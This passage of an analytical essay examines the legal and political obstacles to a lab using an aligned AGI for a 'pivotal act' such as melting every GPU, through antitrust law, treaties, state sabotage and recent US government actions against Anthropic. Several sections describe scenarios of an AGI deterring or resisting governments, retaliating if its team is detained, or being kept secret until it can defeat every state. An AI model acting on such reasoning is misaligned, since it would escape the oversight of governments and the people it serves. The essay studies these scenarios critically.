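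A law-following AI would still allow lawful pivotal acts, and some defenders of pivotal acts think these are the ones that matter. In one online exchange, a defender argued that a pivotal act need not be unilateral, and that an international moratorium would count as one if it worked. Limited AIs could help enforce the moratorium by improving computer security and tracking chips while researchers worked on alignment. The other participant found it hard to imagine officials within a single American agency agreeing to use such powerful tools, let alone the United States and the European Union. This participant still called such acts unilateral because they would take most of the people now in power by surprise.

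A moratorium that held until researchers had solved alignment would be pivotal by Yudkowsky's standard, and governments could make it legal. But this doesn't help a lab that plans to act alone, because the governments' agreement is what makes the moratorium lawful.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes argued that good AGIs would often be unable to protect the world from bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, and the defenders may lack resources. He thought milder measures, such as better cybersecurity and global coordination, were unlikely to be enough. The remaining options he described were extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on a friendly AGI that people could no longer correct.

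Obeying the law puts a defender at a disadvantage against a rogue AGI. The rogue can steal money and take over other people's computers, while the defender may need a warrant to enter a machine that the rogue already controls. This is a good argument for giving the defender more legal powers in advance, but a weaker one for ignoring the law, since Byrnes also thought that the extreme measures were unlikely to happen and could be disastrous if carried out imperfectly.

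### Cooperation can be illegal too

Labs that try to slow down together also take a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

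The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who commit serious violations can go to prison. The Act does not stop companies from jointly asking the government for regulation, even regulation that would benefit them. If the executives only called for a slowdown and lobbied for it, the subscribers have a weak case.

The private contract between labs that one of Critch's commenters proposed would be legally riskier, because it would be an agreement among competitors to stop competing. Good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress.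 A court might give the same answer to labs that defended their contract on safety grounds.

### Yudkowsky's case for law

Yudkowsky now gives that advice himself. In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, he published an essay called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wants governments to gather the specialised chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He admits this means force, but he thinks force is far more tolerable when it comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn and obey. He wants every country to know in advance that the signatories to such an agreement would destroy a forbidden data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

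MIRI has drafted such a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, required. Runs that used between one-hundredth of that limit and the full limit would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than sixteen top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would let people build more capable AI without exceeding the limit.

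Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. They want China included from the start because, if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Passing the treaty into national law would remove most of the legal problems at home. Officials who shut down an illegal data centre would be enforcing the law, and labs that stopped work would be obeying it. Countries that refused to sign would be a harder case, because the treaty would not bind them. Bombing a data centre in North Korea, for example, would still need a justification under the UN Charter. The Security Council could authorise the strike if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

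Yudkowsky's main argument against violence in the essay is that it would not work. If someone attacked one executive or one company, Nvidia would sell the same chips to others and the research would go on. He adds that violence makes the public less sympathetic to a movement. He was writing about people today, and neither argument applies well to a lab whose aligned AGI could melt every GPU on Earth. No other data centre would be left to continue the research, and the lab might not need public sympathy.

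His argument about predictability applies better here. Someone who bought a GPU to play video games could not have avoided the lab's attack by obeying any known rule. The lab could publish its rules first and give everyone time to comply, but then a private company would be making law for the whole world, which is much of what Critch objects to.

According to a commenter, when people asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI, Yudkowsky denied having said that it would be and linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In it, he argues that people who talk themselves into breaking moral rules for the greater good are often wrong, because human brains evolved to find noble reasons for seizing power. He leaves open the possibility that a well-designed AI might not need the rule that ends don't justify means. But humans would still give the orders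 at a lab with an aligned AGI. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, they should distrust their own conclusion that they must burn the GPUs, and the AGI's agreement should reassure them only if they have independent reasons to think it is aligned.

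## Whether a government would act first, and whether it could

In November 2021, Wei Dai asked Yudkowsky whether he expected one or more major governments to back a team that melted the world's GPUs. Dai expected that, without such backing, the nearest authority would arrest the team and confiscate its AGI as soon as the chips melted, then force the team to use it for other goals. That would be worse than an ordinary failure, because the lab would have built an extremely powerful weapon for whoever seized it first.

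Yudkowsky answered that machines able to search the planet for GPUs and melt them without hurting anyone could, with little extra work, melt other things or "demonstrate the credibly threatening ability to do so". They might melt the rifles of soldiers who came for the team. But he called the whole scenario unrealistic, and he could not see how a team would get that far in anything like the current world, even if it had solved alignment. He expected the owners of the big labs and their local governments to keep making an AI more powerful until it destroyed the world, as long as nobody seemed to be doing it on purpose, but not to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. He thought the politics looked "a lot less impossible" than alignment, but he did not know how to solve either problem.

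Dai had not realised that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act included such a large political problem, and suggested that Yudkowsky say so more often, for example on Arbital. Dai worried that researchers might solve alignment and humanity might still lose because nobody had worked on the politics. This complaint is fair, because by Yudkowsky's own definition, melting every GPU would not count as pivotal if an army took the AGI a week later and misused it.

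### Help from a small country

Yudkowsky found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. Dai doubted that a small country would be enough, because larger governments would be very tempted to grab the AGI and the team, and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure after helping to destroy so much of other people's property.

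Under a pact with a lab, Singapore's police would not arrest the team and its courts would not order an arrest. But Singapore could not hold off the United States or China by force. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AGI would deter them. Even so, the pact would give the lab little protection from them before the AGI works, when it would most need an army. Negotiating the pact would also mean telling foreign officials about the plan.

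### Before the AI can defend anyone

Dai predicted that the arrest would come after the act, and Yudkowsky's reply is strongest against an arrest at that point. A government that moved a month before the act would be dealing with an ordinary company. It could find the company's data centres, cut off their electricity, and arrest the researchers at home.

Deterrence also works only if the other side knows about the threat, so a lab could not deter anybody with an AGI it kept secret. But demonstrating the AGI would warn every government that it was running out of time to act. The lab could wait to reveal the AGI until it was strong enough to defeat all of them, but it would have to keep the secret until then.

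Police could also arrest the team without going near the AGI. The team might order the AGI in advance to retaliate if anyone detained them. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also give officials a strong reason to strike before the AGI could carry out the order.

How long a government would have to stop a lab depends on how quickly AI improves. Officials may not have time to intervene if a system goes from harmless to unstoppable in a weekend. If the change takes a year, they will have plenty of warning, and the lab will probably have shown them some of the intermediate models itself.

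Success would not end the danger either. One reader of the 2021 exchange pointed out that engineers could study the chip-melting machines and design a chip the machines would not recognise. A defender replied that a team with such an AI could act again. The team probably could, but it would then have to hold off the world's governments for as long as the ban lasted.

### Sabotage by rival states

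Foreign governments might act before the lab's own government did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

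Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that if the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, everyone else is at its mercy. A lab could therefore alarm Beijing even if it proved that its AGI was perfectly aligned. They are writing about states, but a San Francisco company's plan to burn China's chips would look much the same from China, and officials there might assume that Washington had approved it.

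Hendrycks and colleagues think one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A state could then covertly corrupt the training data or make the GPUs fail more often, and the lab might blame bad luck, because large training runs often go wrong. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, then missiles. A lab could bury its data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long, the cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

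"Superintelligence Strategy" calls mutual sabotage of AI projects the default situation, which overstates the historical evidence. States do sabotage each other's dangerous projects, but they sometimes hold back or only cause a delay. The paper mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet wrecked Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

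### When a strike would be worth it

A simple calculation shows why quiet sabotage would probably come long before missiles. A state gains from attacking a project if

chance the plan would succeed × chance the attack stops it × loss if the plan succeeds > cost of attacking.

Suppose officials count having their country at the mercy of a foreign company as a loss of 100 units, and think any attack has a 50% chance of working. They count covert sabotage as a loss of 1 unit and a missile strike as a loss of 5. Nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000, so a 2% risk of it adds 20 to the expected loss from a missile strike.

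| Attack | Cost | Worth it if the plan's chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 1 | 2% |
| Missile strike with no risk of nuclear war | 5 | 10% |
| Missile strike with a 2% risk of nuclear war | 25 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but most reasonable changes to them would leave the order the same. The lab's own government can act at the least risk, because it can send the police and face nothing worse than lawsuits and a fall in the stock market. So Dai was probably right to worry about that government first.

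By the same calculation, officials would have no reason to attack the lab if they saw its plan's success as a gain. They might see it that way if they agreed with Yudkowsky that careless projects would otherwise kill everyone. But a lab that could persuade the major governments of this could also ask them to shut down the careless projects.

This assumes that officials can estimate the plan's chance of success. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM proposal assumes. A state could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project. Plans for a pivotal act would be even harder to detect, because satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its owners intend to sell a chatbot or destroy every chip on Earth. Hendrycks and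 colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AIs that could check a rival's code without revealing its secrets. Inspectors might learn what a lab was training, but a few executives could still hide what they intended to do with it.

### A weak attempt and nuclear war

A lab might also move too early, with an AI strong enough to frighten a nuclear power but too weak to disarm it. Melting GPUs in data centres is easier than finding submarines under the ocean, so an AI might manage only the first. If the machines melting the GPUs also damaged military computers, commanders could lose part of their warning systems without knowing why. They might conclude that an enemy had disabled the systems to prepare for a nuclear attack, and would have only minutes to decide how to respond.

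The US and Russia have said they might respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. The US government's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could justify a nuclear response, and Russia published a similar policy in 2020. A lab could tell its AI to leave military hardware alone, but then the armed forces could use their chips to train their own AI.

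This is a strong argument against an attempt that might half work. It is weaker against an AI that could disable every missile at once, but the lab would have to be sure of that without a full test. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each kind of sabotage means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. A private lab acting in secret could not reassure anyone in this way.

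### Powers the US government already has

The simplest power is an ordinary search warrant. Federal agents can seize property that someone has used, or intends to use, to commit a crime, and conspiring to wreck other companies' computers is a crime. If an employee took the plan to the FBI, a judge could let agents remove the servers before the AGI had done anything. Dai also predicts that the government would run the AGI for its own purposes, but a warrant would not allow that.

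Officials might turn to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress renews every few years. The president can use it to make companies accept government contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953, so the government can use the Act to make a lab work for it but not to take ownership of the lab.

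Presidents have tried to go further. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do this without authority from Congress, but by then the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks. The steel companies got their mills back. A government that held an AGI for that long could copy it before a court ordered its return.

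### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The US government came close to using the Defense Production Act on a leading lab in February 2026. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree at a meeting on 24 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

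The second threat is the closest thing so far to Dai's prediction that a state would take over a lab's AI and put it to other uses. But Hegseth did not carry it out, and the government took nothing from Anthropic's servers. Instead, on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

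The Act would also have been easier to use here than against a lab with its own AGI. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government needed only new terms for using the same model. If a lab had trained its AGI to refuse a general's orders, the government would need to have it retrained, perhaps by the same people who had trained it to refuse.

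Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. A week later, the Pentagon said Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's worry that an overly constrained AI might shut down unexpectedly and ruin a military operation.

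On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

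A dispute over contract terms is limited evidence of how officials would treat a lab that was planning to attack China, but it does show that the government can act faster than the courts. Hegseth's ultimatum ran for three days. Lin blocked parts of the designation in March, but her final ruling took six months. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference in military decisions during a war. Judges would probably be at least as cautious if the government told them that a lab was about to destroy the Pentagon's computers.

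### Switching a model off

The US government has already forced a lab to withdraw its best models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

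Amazon and other companies had warned that users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 soon afterwards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). TechSpot noted that the agreement did not settle the lawsuits over the blacklist.

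The order is better evidence of the government's power than the blacklist, because Anthropic, a leading lab, obeyed it the same day. But Anthropic cooperated, and it kept its models. A lab planning a pivotal act would not need customers, so it could stop selling its AGI and keep using it in-house. Losing its foreign researchers would slow it down, but if it ignored that part of the order, officials would have to send people to the building to enforce it.

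### The bills before Congress

As of December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up AI model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

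All three would regulate the labs and leave them in private hands. Approval before release would do little to stop a pivotal act, because a lab can melt GPUs with a model it never releases. The evaluators would matter more, since they might notice an unusually powerful model, or staff might confide in them. They would make it easier for the government to act in time, and also to learn that there was an AGI worth taking.

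Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would go further, banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development. Under such a ban, building the AI would be illegal, so officials would not have to prove what the lab meant to do with it. But any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would have to rely on warrants, export controls and the Defense Production Act.
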